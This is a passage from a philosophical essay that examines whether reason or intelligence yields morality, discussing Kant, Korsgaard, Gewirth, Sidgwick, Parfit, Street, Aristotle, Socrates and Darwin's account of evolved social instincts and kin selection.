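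Kant's claim is about *practical reason*, the ability to decide what to do on principle, and doesn't imply that clever people will behave well. He says that people need no shrewdness or wide experience to use his test, and that an ordinary person has as good a chance of being right as a philosopher, who is more easily confused by irrelevant considerations. He opens his book by warning that understanding, wit and judgement can become extremely harmful in someone whose will isn't good. He also thinks a cool head makes a villain both more dangerous and more abominable.

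### Korsgaard on reflection

Korsgaard's own theory starts from a difference between people and other animals. She thinks an animal attends to the world and not to its own mind. A dog that sees a sausage on the counter wants it and takes it. A person can notice that she wants the sausage and ask whether that is any reason to take it. Once she has asked, the desire no longer settles what she does, and she needs a reason to act on it. Korsgaard says she means the kind of mind that makes thoughtfulness possible, not how thoughtful a particular person is. So a dull person has this capacity as fully as a brilliant one. Korsgaard doesn't base the contrast on experiments, and some animals may have more of the capacity than she allows.

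Korsgaard illustrates where reflection can lead with a lawyer whose client has left a fortune to medical research. The lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could destroy this will without anyone knowing. The thought disgusts her, but she has read Hume and believes that people disapprove of such acts only because they usually do harm. This one would do good, so she begins to distrust her disgust. But she can then ask why usefulness should count as a reason either. Korsgaard thinks the lawyer can stop questioning only when she reaches a principle she endorses as her own.

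People find such principles in what Korsgaard calls a *practical identity*, a description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living. It may come from her religion, family or work. A psychiatrist who identifies with her work won't gossip about her patients. But a knight whose identity lies in his reputation may feel he has to duel a man who insulted him, so practical identities can support bad conduct as well as good. Korsgaard also concedes that Kant's argument about free will shows only that a person needs some law, and an egoist has one, which is to pursue his own interests over his whole life.

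To get from there to morality, she argues roughly as follows:

1. A being that reflects on its desires can act only if it treats something as a reason.
2. What a person treats as a reason depends on some practical identity that she values.
3. She needs a practical identity because she is human, meaning a reflective animal that can't act without one.
4. If her being human didn't matter, none of the reasons that depend on it would matter either.
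5. So anyone who acts for reasons must value humanity, at least in herself.

In *Valuing Our Humanity*, a later restatement, Korsgaard says that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves.

Step 4 is the doubtful one. A man with hay fever values tissues only because he has hay fever, but he doesn't have to value hay fever. Perhaps a woman can likewise value her garden because she is human, without valuing her humanity. Korsgaard would answer that the man can step back from his hay fever and wish it away, whereas nobody can step back from being a creature who needs reasons and still have a reason to do anything. That shows that the woman needs her humanity in order to act, but not obviously that she must value it.

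### Gewirth's argument and the computer

Another American philosopher, Alan Gewirth, tried to derive morality from claims that every agent has to accept. By an agent he means someone who acts voluntarily for purposes of their own. The main steps, in the first person, are:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
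4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. I hold this simply because I am an agent, so every agent has the same right.

If the argument works, anyone who acts at all and denies other people this right contradicts himself.

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) translates Gewirth's argument into formal logic and verifies it with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. An ordinary laptop can check the full proof in under a second. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wanted to show that a computer could handle a complicated ethical theory without drastic simplification, not to defend Gewirth's theory.

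They found that the argument needed some premises that Gewirth hadn't spelled out:

- If an agent necessarily regards something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be so.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs if, and only if, it can't come about in the actual circumstances.
- If something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible. This replaces Kant's more familiar principle that "ought" implies "can".

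The proof is then fairly short. I necessarily regard my freedom and well-being as good, so I ought to have them. It therefore ought to be possible for me to have them, which means that nobody ought to interfere, and this is what the proof defines as a right. Since "I" could be any agent, every agent has this right. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used a program to confirm that the premises can all be true together.

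The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true. Anyone who rejects the conclusion now has to reject a premise, and can't just say that there must be a mistake somewhere in the reasoning.

The premise about goodness is the most open to doubt. An egoist can agree that he necessarily values his own freedom and therefore ought to protect it. But the "ought" in the premise isn't relative to any particular person, which is why the proof can derive a duty for everybody from it. The premise therefore assumes something very close to what Gewirth was supposed to prove. The premise about interference is also odd. Taken literally, it implies that if a landslide traps a lone walker, somebody has interfered with her. A better definition might still support the proof, but someone would have to supply it and run the proof again.

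### Smith's convergence argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Michael Smith among the moral realists who accept Hume's view of motivation. Yet in *The Moral Problem* (1994) he argued that morality is a requirement of reason. In outline:

1. To judge that an act is right is to judge that there is a reason to do it.
2. There is a reason to do something in given circumstances only if fully rational people would all want it done in those circumstances. Fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and their desires form a coherent whole.
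3. Fully rational people would come to want the same things done in at least some circumstances that call for moral judgement.
4. So some moral judgements are true, and anyone who doesn't want to act on them is less than fully rational.

A selfish woman finds a wallet and keeps it. Hume would say that she could learn every relevant fact, make her desires consistent and still want to keep it. Smith's argument implies that, if returning it is right, she would want to return it once she had done both.

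The third step is a prediction about reasoners who don't exist. Smith supported it by pointing out that moral arguments sometimes bring people to agree, as they eventually did about slavery. This is some evidence, but people who come to agree may have had similar sympathies all along, so it is weak evidence about a reasoner who started out with none. Smith's later example of Shinger and Shcanlon, who reason excellently and still disagree, counts against the prediction. He has since turned to an argument from what it is to be an agent.

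### From my freedom to yours

Suppose that Korsgaard or Gewirth has shown that I must value my own freedom. Consistency then requires me to admit that you must value your freedom for the same reason, but it doesn't require me to value your freedom too. In the same way, a striker can consistently try to score while knowing that the goalkeeper has just as good a reason to stop him.

Korsgaard accepts this objection to arguments from consistency. She also thinks that even if such an argument worked, it would give me the wrong sort of duty, because I would owe it to myself rather than to you to treat you well.

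Korsgaard's own solution is that reasons were never private. She compares them with the meanings of words. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that any language must be possible to share in principle, because otherwise nothing would distinguish using a word correctly from merely seeming to. Korsgaard thinks reasons must be shareable too. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will probably feel that you owe them an explanation, such as being late for an appointment. When a student and a teacher look for a time to meet, each treats the other's commitments as reasons in a joint decision.

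This describes well how decent people deal with each other. But a reason can be public in the sense that everyone can understand it, yet not be a reason for everyone to act. A striker taking a penalty, for example, understands the goalkeeper's reason for wanting to stop the ball, but uses it to guess which way he will dive.

### Enoch's "shmagent"

David Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, argues against the strategy of deriving norms from what it is to be an agent. He imagines a sceptic who accepts everything Korsgaard says about agency and then asks why he should be an agent. The sceptic would rather be a "shmagent", someone very like an agent who lacks whatever feature is supposed to generate the norms.

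Enoch compares agency with chess. The aim of chess determines which move is correct, but a player has no reason to make that move unless she has a reason to play. If the building is about to collapse, she should get out instead of making the move. Likewise, Enoch argues, the norms of agency have no authority over anyone who has no reason to be an agent, and those norms can't themselves provide that reason.

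Ferrero (2009) replies in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that agency, unlike chess, can't be assessed from outside. A person can stop playing chess and consider whether to go on, but considering whether to be an agent means weighing reasons for action, which already exercises agency. The sceptic who demands a reason to be an agent is therefore already doing what he claims not to care about. He can leave agency by falling asleep or killing himself, but he can't argue for leaving it without exercising it.

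Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, also rejects Enoch's objection, but he doesn't think that agency is inescapable. We may have to act in order to stop being agents, but he also has to do something in his office, such as standing up, before he can leave it, and that doesn't make the office inescapable. He leaves open whether it would help if agency were inescapable, but he mentions Enoch's doubt that this would give agency any authority. For example, a man falling from a great height can't stop falling, and it makes no sense to ask whether he should.

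Silverstein separates two questions the sceptic might be asking. If the sceptic is an agent wondering whether to remain one, his question makes sense, and he can use the norms of agency to answer it. Those norms may even call for a soldier to throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. If the sceptic isn't an agent, he isn't engaged in practical reasoning. Silverstein holds that asking what reasons one has makes sense only from an agent's point of view, so there is no further question to answer.

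Silverstein's reply may protect the norms of agency, whatever they turn out to be, but it doesn't show that those norms include morality. Ferrero says he isn't trying to show this, and he notes that some critics think agency is too thin to yield any substantive principles. A selfish man can weigh reasons, make plans and carry them out, so he can be selfish without being a shmagent.

### The consistent egoist

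Suppose an egoist looks after his own interests and expects everyone else to look after theirs. Kant would tell him that he can't will a world in which nobody helps anyone, because he may one day need help. The egoist could answer that he would accept help if somebody offered it, but has never claimed that anyone ought to. Kant would say that the egoist is then acting on a principle he can't endorse for everyone. The egoist would agree and ask why that matters.

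Thomas Nagel's argument, which Korsgaard adopts, is harder to reject. Suppose a man is tormenting a stranger, who asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. He would not only dislike it but resent it, which would involve thinking that his tormentor had a reason to stop. That reason would come from his being a person who objects. The stranger is also a person who objects, so the man already accepts that he has a reason to stop.

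This argument is strong against nearly everyone, because nearly everyone resents mistreatment. The egoist can escape it only by giving up resentment. He could still hate pain, fight back and call the police, but he couldn't think that his attacker had wronged him. Korsgaard thinks the argument never really fails, since even hearing the stranger's words as words means recognising the stranger as someone. But it is possible to recognise someone as a person without caring what happens to them, as con men often do. An egoist without resentment would be strange and rather frightening, but nobody has shown that he would be contradicting himself.

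### Whether wrongdoing is a failure of reason

People do wrong every day without any obvious lapse in their thinking. This doesn't refute Kant or Korsgaard, because neither claims that reason always determines what people do. Korsgaard distinguishes reason's authority from its power. When people act against their own considered judgement, they often punish themselves with guilt, and she takes this as a sign that they accept the judgement's authority over them.

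Her account fits weak-willed people well. The student who cheats while believing it wrong has failed by his own standards, and it seems fair to call that a failure of reason. It is harder to say this of someone who feels no guilt and sees nothing to regret. Philosophers often use psychopaths to test the claim.

Many philosophers who think that moral beliefs can motivate without a prior desire must say that someone who seems to make a moral judgement but isn't moved by it is making a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the person hasn't fully understood the situation or hasn't really made the judgement. Without independent evidence of the mistake, this looks like the Humean habit of finding a calm desire whenever one is needed.

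Minkow may have been making the kind of error Kant describes. He broke the rules he taught to others, and his excuse about paying the money back suggests that he felt some need to justify his actions. If so, he was treating himself as an exception without good reason. But if he never thought he needed to justify them, and just wanted the money and knew how to get it, then Kant's charge of irrationality depends on a premise that Minkow could have rejected without making any mistake in his calculations.

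## The view that intelligence discovers moral truth

Kant and Korsgaard looked for morality in what people commit themselves to simply by reasoning. Moral realists think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or feels, and many of them believe that people can find out which, much as they find out that seven is a prime number. If they are right, someone may do wrong out of ignorance, and thinking harder might help. Socrates went further and held that nobody does wrong knowingly.

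### Socrates on wrongdoing as ignorance

Most people, Socrates says in Plato's *Protagoras* (in a translation of 1924), treat knowledge like a slave that passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. They say that they often know what is best and do something else because pleasure overcomes them. Socrates thinks this never happens. He develops his argument in conversation with Protagoras, a famous teacher:

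1. People call some pleasures bad, such as those of food and drink, only because they later bring disease, poverty and other pains, or cost people greater pleasures. They call surgery and military service good, though painful, only because of the pleasure or relief that follows.
2. So they judge good and bad by pleasure and pain alone.
3. To say that pleasure overcame a man who knew better is therefore to say that he accepted a larger amount of pain for a smaller amount of pleasure.
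4. Nobody knowingly makes a bargain like that.
5. So the man must have misjudged the amounts.

Socrates explains the misjudgement by comparing it with eyesight. Pleasures, like objects, look bigger when they are close. Suppose an evening's drinking gives a man 10 units of pleasure and the hangover gives him 15 units of pain, so that drinking leaves him 5 units worse off. If the hangover looks half its real size because it is a day away, he counts it as 7.5 and expects to gain 2.5. He needs skill in measurement. Plato has Socrates conclude that being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree".

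Socrates then applies this to courage, which Protagoras had thought quite different from the other virtues because some very brave men are unjust and ignorant. They have agreed that going to war is honourable, and therefore good and pleasant. A coward who refuses to go must then be mistaken about what is worth fearing. Protagoras nods reluctantly and soon stops answering.

Socrates may not have believed the second step himself. Wilburn reads the argument as directed at what most people, and Protagoras in particular, are inclined to think about pleasure. The fourth step is doubtful too. A stick half in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and a nearby pleasure may still attract someone who has measured it correctly.

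Even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only that imprudence is ignorance. The man with the hangover harmed himself, but when Barry Minkow stole from his church, his parishioners bore the loss, and a calculation of his own pleasures would leave out their pain. To show that theft is ignorance, Socrates would also need to show that injustice always harms the thief more than it benefits him. Plato argues for something like this in the *Republic*, but it is much harder to believe than the claim that drinkers underestimate hangovers.

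### Aristotle on weakness of will

Aristotle replies in *Characters Other Than Virtue and Vice*, the seventh book of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, that Socrates' theory plainly conflicts with experience. A man who gives in to temptation doesn't think the act is good until he feels the passion. Aristotle distinguishes this weak-willed man, who acts against his principles, from the profligate, who pursues the pleasure of the moment because he has decided that he always should.

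Some of Aristotle's contemporaries compromised by holding that passion can defeat mere opinion but never knowledge. Aristotle answers that some people hold their opinions as firmly as others hold what they know. He adds that if the weak-willed man had only a hesitant belief, we would pardon him for giving it up under strong desire, but we blame him.

Aristotle's explanation is that people can know something in more than one way. A sleeping geometer knows geometry but isn't using it. Likewise, a man may accept a general rule against eating sweets but, with a cake in front of him, think only that sweet things are pleasant and that the cake is sweet. His appetite then leads him to eat it. Reciting the rule while he eats is little evidence that he is using what he knows, because drunk men can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles. Aristotle concedes part of Socrates' point, since he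 holds that passion overcomes only the man's grasp of the particular thing in front of him, not knowledge in the strict sense.

Aristotle's account fits people who get carried away, but it fits less well with a smoker who lights a cigarette while explaining, accurately and with some feeling, what it will do to her lungs. Aristotle would have to say that she is repeating the words without really understanding them, but she seems to understand them.

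Weakness of will also limits what argument can do. Aristotle considers the puzzle that the profligate might seem easier to cure than the weak-willed man, since someone could change the profligate's convictions, while the weak-willed man already has the right ones. He quotes a proverb about this: "If water chokes you, what will you wash it down with?" He also notices that weakness can improve conduct when a person's feelings are better than his plan. In Sophocles' play *Philoctetes*, Odysseus persuades Neoptolemus to take part in a deception, but Neoptolemus fails to carry it through because lying pains him.

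### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle's other reply is about people who don't waver. In the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he defines *cleverness* as the ability to do whatever leads to the goal one has set. It is admirable if the goal is noble and mere smartness if the goal is bad. A clever scoundrel can calculate correctly and get what he was after, which Aristotle describes as getting a great evil for himself. *Practical wisdom* includes both cleverness and the ability to see which goals are worth having.

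Aristotle thinks that nobody can see what is best without a good character. Reasoning about what to do starts from some view of what is best, and he holds that wickedness distorts that view. A vain man, for example, may start from the belief that admiration is the best thing in life. Every later step may be valid, so getting better at drawing inferences won't reveal the error. He needed a better upbringing, in which he practised acting well until he came to enjoy it.

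Aristotle also separates practical wisdom, which prescribes what to do, from *understanding*, which is only the ability to judge soundly what someone else says about practical matters. Minkow's lectures to accountants showed a good deal of understanding in this sense.

Good character, in turn, needs practical wisdom. Children and animals can be naturally brave or gentle, but Aristotle compares these dispositions without reason to a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily. A naturally generous woman might keep lending money to a brother who gambles it away, meaning well but making him worse. To be fully generous, she has to work out what will help him. Full virtue and practical wisdom therefore require each other. Aristotle adds that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues, so he thinks people who seem brave but are mean have only natural bravery.

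This looks circular, since a child would need each before she could acquire the other. The usual answer is that the two develop together. Parents make a child share her toys before she understands why. She begins to care whether her friend is upset, and caring helps her notice when sharing matters.

A more serious problem is that moral training can go wrong without anyone noticing. Aristotle was exceptionally intelligent and, by the standards of his city, well brought up, yet he defended slavery. If only good people can see the right goals, we need a way to identify them, but people whom a society has trained badly will tend to pick one another. On Aristotle's account, intelligence is necessary for moral knowledge but far from sufficient, and people can't easily use it to check the goals that their character supplies.

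### Sidgwick's self-evident principles

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher at Cambridge, hoped to find moral truths that anyone could check by careful thought. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, sets four tests for a principle that seems self-evident:

- Its terms must be clear and precise.
- It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection.
- It must be consistent with the other principles one accepts.
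- Other people who are equally likely to be right must not deny it.

The second test matters because, as he says, people easily mistake strong feelings, and opinions they have heard many times, for insights. He compares morality with etiquette. People often see what is polite as instantly as they see what is right, although custom alone determines what is polite.

Most ordinary moral rules fail these tests. Everyone agrees that people should keep promises until somebody asks whether this includes promises made under a misunderstanding, and then they disagree. But Sidgwick thinks that a few very abstract principles pass:

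- *Justice*: it can't be right for A to treat B in a way that would be wrong for B to treat A merely because they are two different people. There has to be some relevant difference in their natures or circumstances.
- *Prudence*: the mere fact that something comes later is no reason to care about it less. People may still discount the future because it is uncertain.
- *Benevolence*: each person ought to regard anyone else's good as much as his own, unless it is smaller, or he is less sure of it or less able to bring it about.

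Sidgwick derives the principle of benevolence from two further claims. The first is that no individual's good matters more than another's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He reaches this by analogy with a single life, whose good is made up of the good at different times, with no time counting for more just because of when it is. The good of everyone is similarly made up of the goods of individuals. The second claim is that, as a rational being, he is bound to aim at good generally and not just at a part of it. Sidgwick softens the result by saying that people usually do most good by looking after those close to them. Peter Singer, who shares much of this outlook, thinks such reasoning has helped to widen people's concern beyond their own group.

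Sidgwick found these principles as self-evident as the axiom that if equals are added to equals, the wholes are equal. People know that there is no largest prime number even though they cannot see or touch that fact, so the comparison with mathematics answers the common objection to moral realism that nobody can see or touch a moral fact. Sidgwick was also untroubled by questions about where moral beliefs come from, because nobody had shown that the causes of these beliefs tended to make them false. The philosopher Sharon Street has since argued, in her "Darwinian dilemma", that evolution seriously threatens beliefs of this kind.

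But much depends on the claim that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally. Suppose a woman can accept 10 units of pain to spare a stranger 12. An egoist can agree that 12 is more than 10, and that her suffering would be better from an impartial point of view, but deny that she has to take that point of view. Sidgwick took this objection seriously. He says that rational egoism implies the principle of prudence, while benevolence supplies the basis for utilitarianism, and he thought it irrational for a person to sacrifice his own happiness. He could not show from experience that duty and happiness always coincide. So two principles he found compelling may require opposite actions from the woman, which is awkward because his third test is consistency.

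### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit also wanted to show that ethics and practical reason are objective. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, describes this as Parfit's central concern. Hume had said that a preference is contrary to reason only if it rests on a mistake about facts or means. Parfit replied by describing a preference that rests on no such mistake and still seems irrational.

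Parfit begins with the fact that people sometimes put off an ordeal, such as having a tooth out, though they know the delay will make it worse. He told the journal *Cogito* (1995) that the extra pain is a reason not to wait, and that having the pain later is no reason to wait, because the delay won't make it hurt less or make it any less theirs. He then imagines a man who cares equally about every day of his future except Tuesdays. The man is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a coming Tuesday, so he chooses agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Monday. He knows how much it will hurt and that he will be the one it hurts. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

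If this man is irrational, then a person can be irrational in what he wants for its own sake, and not only in his factual beliefs, his choice of means or the consistency of his desires. Hume's position would then be wrong as a general claim about ends.

Street wrote a paper defending the man. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports that she separates two versions of him. In one, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges to have agony on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo this, almost as if a new person took over his body once a week. In the other, he remains indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street suggests that this second man, pictured in detail, resembles a Buddhist monk who stays calm on hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so his choice no longer looks mad.

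Chappell replies that this second man's preference isn't about Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. To test the original idea, we need a man whose pains feel the same every day and who cares about the date as such. Chappell imagines experimenters offering him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, which they would inflict after convincing him that it was Wednesday so that he couldn't detach himself from it. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he looks as irrational as ever.

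Chappell's version is better because it removes the difference in experience that made the man seem sane. But the argument still rests on our sense that his choice is irrational, and Street can reply that we only find him bizarre. The lesson also may not extend to selfishness. Almost everyone thinks it is arbitrary and foolish to disregard one's own future pain because it will fall on a Tuesday. Sidgwick's principle of benevolence implies that it is also arbitrary to disregard pain because it is someone else's, but many people who would laugh at indifference to Tuesdays think that the difference between oneself and a stranger is a real one.

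### The coherent Caligula

Street holds more broadly that what a person has reason to do depends on what she already values, once she has made those values consistent and got her facts right. In Street's view, practical reason doesn't supply any particular values by itself. It works on the values people start with, which differ. Walden points out that if someone's values leave out his own pain on Tuesdays or the suffering of others, this view gives no ground for saying that he has a reason to avoid that pain or ease that suffering.

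The standard test of this view is a character called the ideally coherent Caligula, after the Roman emperor. He values torturing people for its own sake. He knows exactly what they feel, he has thought it through, and none of his other values conflicts with this one. Street accepts that he has reason to torture people and is making no mistake.

Most readers find this repugnant, and she offers three replies. Real people almost never have perfectly coherent values, so any actual torturer probably has motives that count against what he does. Someone who did meet the conditions would be so unlike us that we should be wary of our reactions to him. And his having a reason to torture doesn't give anyone else a reason to let him, so we still have strong reason to lock him up.

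Those replies make the view easier to accept, but a realist will say that they miss the point. The victims' complaint against Caligula isn't just that the rest of us dislike what he does. The realist thinks he has overlooked the fact that their agony is a reason not to torture them. The realist must then explain how Caligula could discover this fact. Someone who is wrong about arithmetic will eventually find that his accounts don't balance, but Caligula could be wrong about torture without anything in his life ever going differently from how he expects.

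Some realists avoid this by allowing that Caligula speaks a different language. Street had pointed out that another community might use "good" for a different property, with no independent standard to settle whose use is better. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) endorses Timothy Williamson's 2025 reply that even if the two groups aren't disagreeing, each may still be stating a truth that holds whatever anyone thinks. What "good" refers to depends on its speakers, as with any word, but the facts about that property may not. This seems right, and it protects realism, but it does little for the victims, because Caligula could learn our word, agree that torture isn't good in our sense, and go on aiming at what he calls good.

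### Knowing a moral truth and caring about it

Suppose Caligula now accepts Sidgwick's principle and sincerely agrees that his victim's good matters as much as his own. On Hume's view, he still won't put down the knife unless he also cares about his victim or about doing right.

Sidgwick would disagree. By calling a judgement about what someone ought to do a dictate of reason, he means that it gives rational beings a motive to act on it, simply because they are rational. In human beings other motives compete with this one, and he thinks it is perhaps not usually the strongest. His claim is much more modest than Socrates', because it allows that people can know what is right and fail to do it. But it still implies that no rational person could know what is right and have no motive at all to do it.

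The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out different ways that realists who agree with him have explained the link. Some think believing an act is right is enough to move a person. Others think the belief produces a desire, and the two together move her. Some philosophers influenced by Aristotle hold that only a full appreciation of a situation, informed by a good understanding of how to live, reliably moves a person. On their view, a man who agrees that his neighbour is lonely but doesn't visit her hasn't appreciated her loneliness as a kinder man would.

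Russ Shafer-Landau supports the idea that belief can motivate without desire with the example of a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer. She enrols in law school, finds the work unfulfilling, and drops out after a summer of carpentry that she loves. He thinks she never wanted to be a lawyer, so her belief that she did must have motivated her to enrol. But she may have wanted something else, such as the salary or her parents' approval. The example shows that people can be wrong about which desire motivated them, but it is weak evidence that no desire did.

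The link between knowledge and motive makes moral realism harder to defend. J. L. Mackie argued that a truth which moved anyone who grasped it would need "to-be-pursuedness somehow built into it", and that nothing else we know of is like that. Realists can reduce this difficulty by saying that moral facts move only rational people. But then being rational has to include being disposed to respond to moral reasons, since Caligula may be excellent at inference. A person could lack that disposition and score very highly on any intelligence test, so the explanation no longer connects morality with intelligence in the narrow sense. The Aristotelian version has the same result, because the full appreciation it requires depends partly on character.

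Other realists, such as Peter Railton, accept Hume's view that motivation needs a desire. They can say that cruelty really is wrong and that Caligula may know it and not care. This position is easier to believe, but it gives up the hope that discovering moral truth will be enough to make anyone good. Sidgwick came close to admitting the same limit. He says he doesn't know how to give a notion of moral obligation to someone who looks carefully into his own mind and finds none.

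### Disagreement among moral philosophers

If intelligence discovers moral truth, able people who spend their lives on moral questions ought to come to agree, or at least get closer. In many ways they haven't. Suppose a man promised a dying friend that he would scatter her ashes on a Scottish island, but could now spend the fare on vaccines for children. A utilitarian such as Sidgwick will look for the choice that does the most good. W. D. Ross, a later philosopher who also believed in self-evident moral truths, thought that a promise has weight apart from the good that keeping it does, though other duties can outweigh it. Ross thought this self-evident after careful reflection, but Sidgwick, who had reflected just as carefully on the duty to keep promises, reported that it was not self-evident to him.

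Sidgwick argues that if two people contradict each other, at least one of them is mistaken. Someone who has no more reason to suspect the other person of error than themselves should become neutral after comparing the two judgements, at least for a time. He admits that they may feel certain again whenever they reconsider the disputed principle, and so swing between conviction and neutrality. He calls this "something very different from scientific certitude".

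Realists have some good replies to the argument from disagreement. Disagreement shows that someone is wrong, as one would expect if there were a truth to be wrong about. Moral philosophers also agree on a great deal, including that torturing people for fun is wrong, and argue mostly about hard cases and about what explains the easy ones. Philosophers also disagree about moral realism itself, so if disagreement among able people required neutrality, those who reject realism would have to give up their confidence too.

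Agreement on easy cases is evidence, but Sidgwick's own survey of common morality limits how much we can conclude from it. He found that people agreed about moral rules while the rules were vague, and stopped agreeing once anyone made them precise enough to apply. Philosophers who share a culture and teachers may also agree without having discovered anything. Saying that their opponents lack insight doesn't solve this problem unless they can identify insight by something other than agreement with themselves.

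Mathematicians are better placed to settle disagreements about a proof, because they can check it line by line or have a computer do so. A computer has checked Gewirth's argument for universal rights, but philosophers can still dispute his premises. Moral principles are more fairly compared with the axioms from which proofs start, and mathematicians have disagreed about those. For about two thousand years nearly everyone took Euclid's assumption about parallel lines to be true of space, and then mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. They could study both kinds of geometry, but the man with the ashes has only one fare and must choose what to spend it on.

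So the disagreement is evidence that intelligence and training aren't enough to find moral truths reliably, at least when weighing one serious consideration against another. It is much weaker evidence that there are no moral truths, and doesn't show that there are none. Someone who feels sure about the ashes has reason to be less sure after learning that Sidgwick and Ross would have thought about it as carefully as he did and reached different conclusions.

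## The view that morality grew from evolved social instincts

Charles Darwin asked how an animal could come to have a conscience, while Sidgwick and Ross asked which moral principles are true. Darwin believed he was the first to approach his question purely as a naturalist. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had independently worked out the theory of natural selection, said in 1869 that he doubted it could explain the human mind or morality. Hale (2021), in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, describes Darwin's 1871 book on human evolution as largely a reply to Wallace.

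### Darwin's proposition

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, proposes that any animal with well-marked social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. He counts the affection between parents and their young among these instincts. The argument has four steps:

1. Social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, feel some sympathy for them and help them. These feelings extend only to its own group, not to the whole species.
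2. Once the animal can remember and reflect, it keeps comparing its past actions with its instincts. It feels dissatisfied when it sees that a brief impulse got the better of a social instinct that is always present.
3. Once it has language, the group can say how each member ought to behave. Members care about the group's opinion because they sympathise with one another.
4. Habit strengthens the social instincts and the readiness to do what the group wants.

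The second step is meant to explain remorse. Suppose a hungry man steals his neighbour's dinner. At the time, his hunger is stronger than his concern for his neighbour. An hour later the hunger has gone and he can barely recall what it felt like, but he still likes his neighbour and still minds what people think of him, so he regrets the theft. Darwin also imagines a swallow that flies south in autumn and leaves her chicks to die, as swallows sometimes do. He says that if she had a human memory, she would feel agonising remorse when she arrived.

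This is a good account of regret, but it doesn't fully explain the thought that one *ought* to have acted differently. A persistent desire need not be a moral one. If a man envied his brother all his life and was once kind to him on impulse, Darwin's second step seems to imply that he would feel remorse for the kindness. Darwin sees part of this difficulty and admits that the wish for other people's property is about as persistent as any desire. He replies that thieves usually enjoy having a thing less than they expected.

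The third step helps, because people learn from the group's opinion which of their lasting desires to be ashamed of. But groups can approve of terrible things. Darwin repeats a magistrate's story about a man on a farm in Western Australia whose wife had died of disease and who believed he owed it to her to kill a woman of a distant tribe. The magistrate threatened him with prison for life. The man stayed on the farm for months, grew thin and said his wife's spirit was haunting him. Then he disappeared for more than a year and came back in excellent health, having reportedly killed someone. If the story is true, his conscience troubled him until he committed a murder.

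### The hive-bees

Darwin thought an intelligent social animal could develop a morality different from ours. If people lived exactly as hive-bees do, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. These people would still have a conscience, and a woman who failed to kill her brother might feel guilty.

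Sidgwick objected in a review that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder way of limiting the population. Darwin, relying on Victorian reports about tribal peoples, answered that humans had often solved the same problem by killing baby girls. They disagreed about whether intelligence is enough to produce moral concern. If Sidgwick's principle of benevolence is evident to any rational being, a sufficiently intelligent bee should see that her brother's good matters as much as anyone else's. On Darwin's view, she would also need some sympathy for her brother, which bees lack.

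The example can't settle the matter, because Darwin stipulates what the bees would think. It does show that, under his theory, two equally intelligent species could have different moralities without either having reasoned badly. The writer Frances Power Cobbe thought that general acceptance of the theory would end human virtue, but Darwin hoped that few people's virtue was so fragile. Philosophers still argue about whether an evolutionary origin should make people doubt their moral beliefs.

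Darwin nevertheless gave reason a large role in morality. When small tribes unite into larger ones, he says, each person can see by "the simplest reason" that he should extend his sympathies to everyone in the nation, including people he will never meet. After that, only an artificial barrier stops him from extending them to all of humanity. Reason directs sympathy that people already have, much as Hume would have expected.

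### How concern for others can evolve

Other things being equal, an animal that gives away food should leave fewer descendants than one that eats it. So Darwin's first step needs an explanation, and biologists now have several.

The first is *kin selection*. A gene that disposes an animal to help its relatives can spread, because the relatives may carry copies of the same gene. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when this happens. According to *Hamilton's rule*, selection favours helping when

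r × b > c

where c is what the helper loses in offspring, b is what the recipient gains, and r is how closely they are related. For full sisters r is 1/2. Suppose a woman gives her sister food that would have let her raise one more child, and the sister raises three more children with it. Then r × b is 1/2 × 3, or 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1, so selection favours the gift. For a half-sister r is 1/4 and the sum comes to 0.75, so selection works against the same gift.

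Selection can produce roughly the behavior that Hamilton's rule predicts by making people fond of those they grew up with, so nobody has to do the calculation. A woman may care about her sister entirely for her sister's sake, without secretly looking after her own genes, and the rule helps explain why people can care like that.

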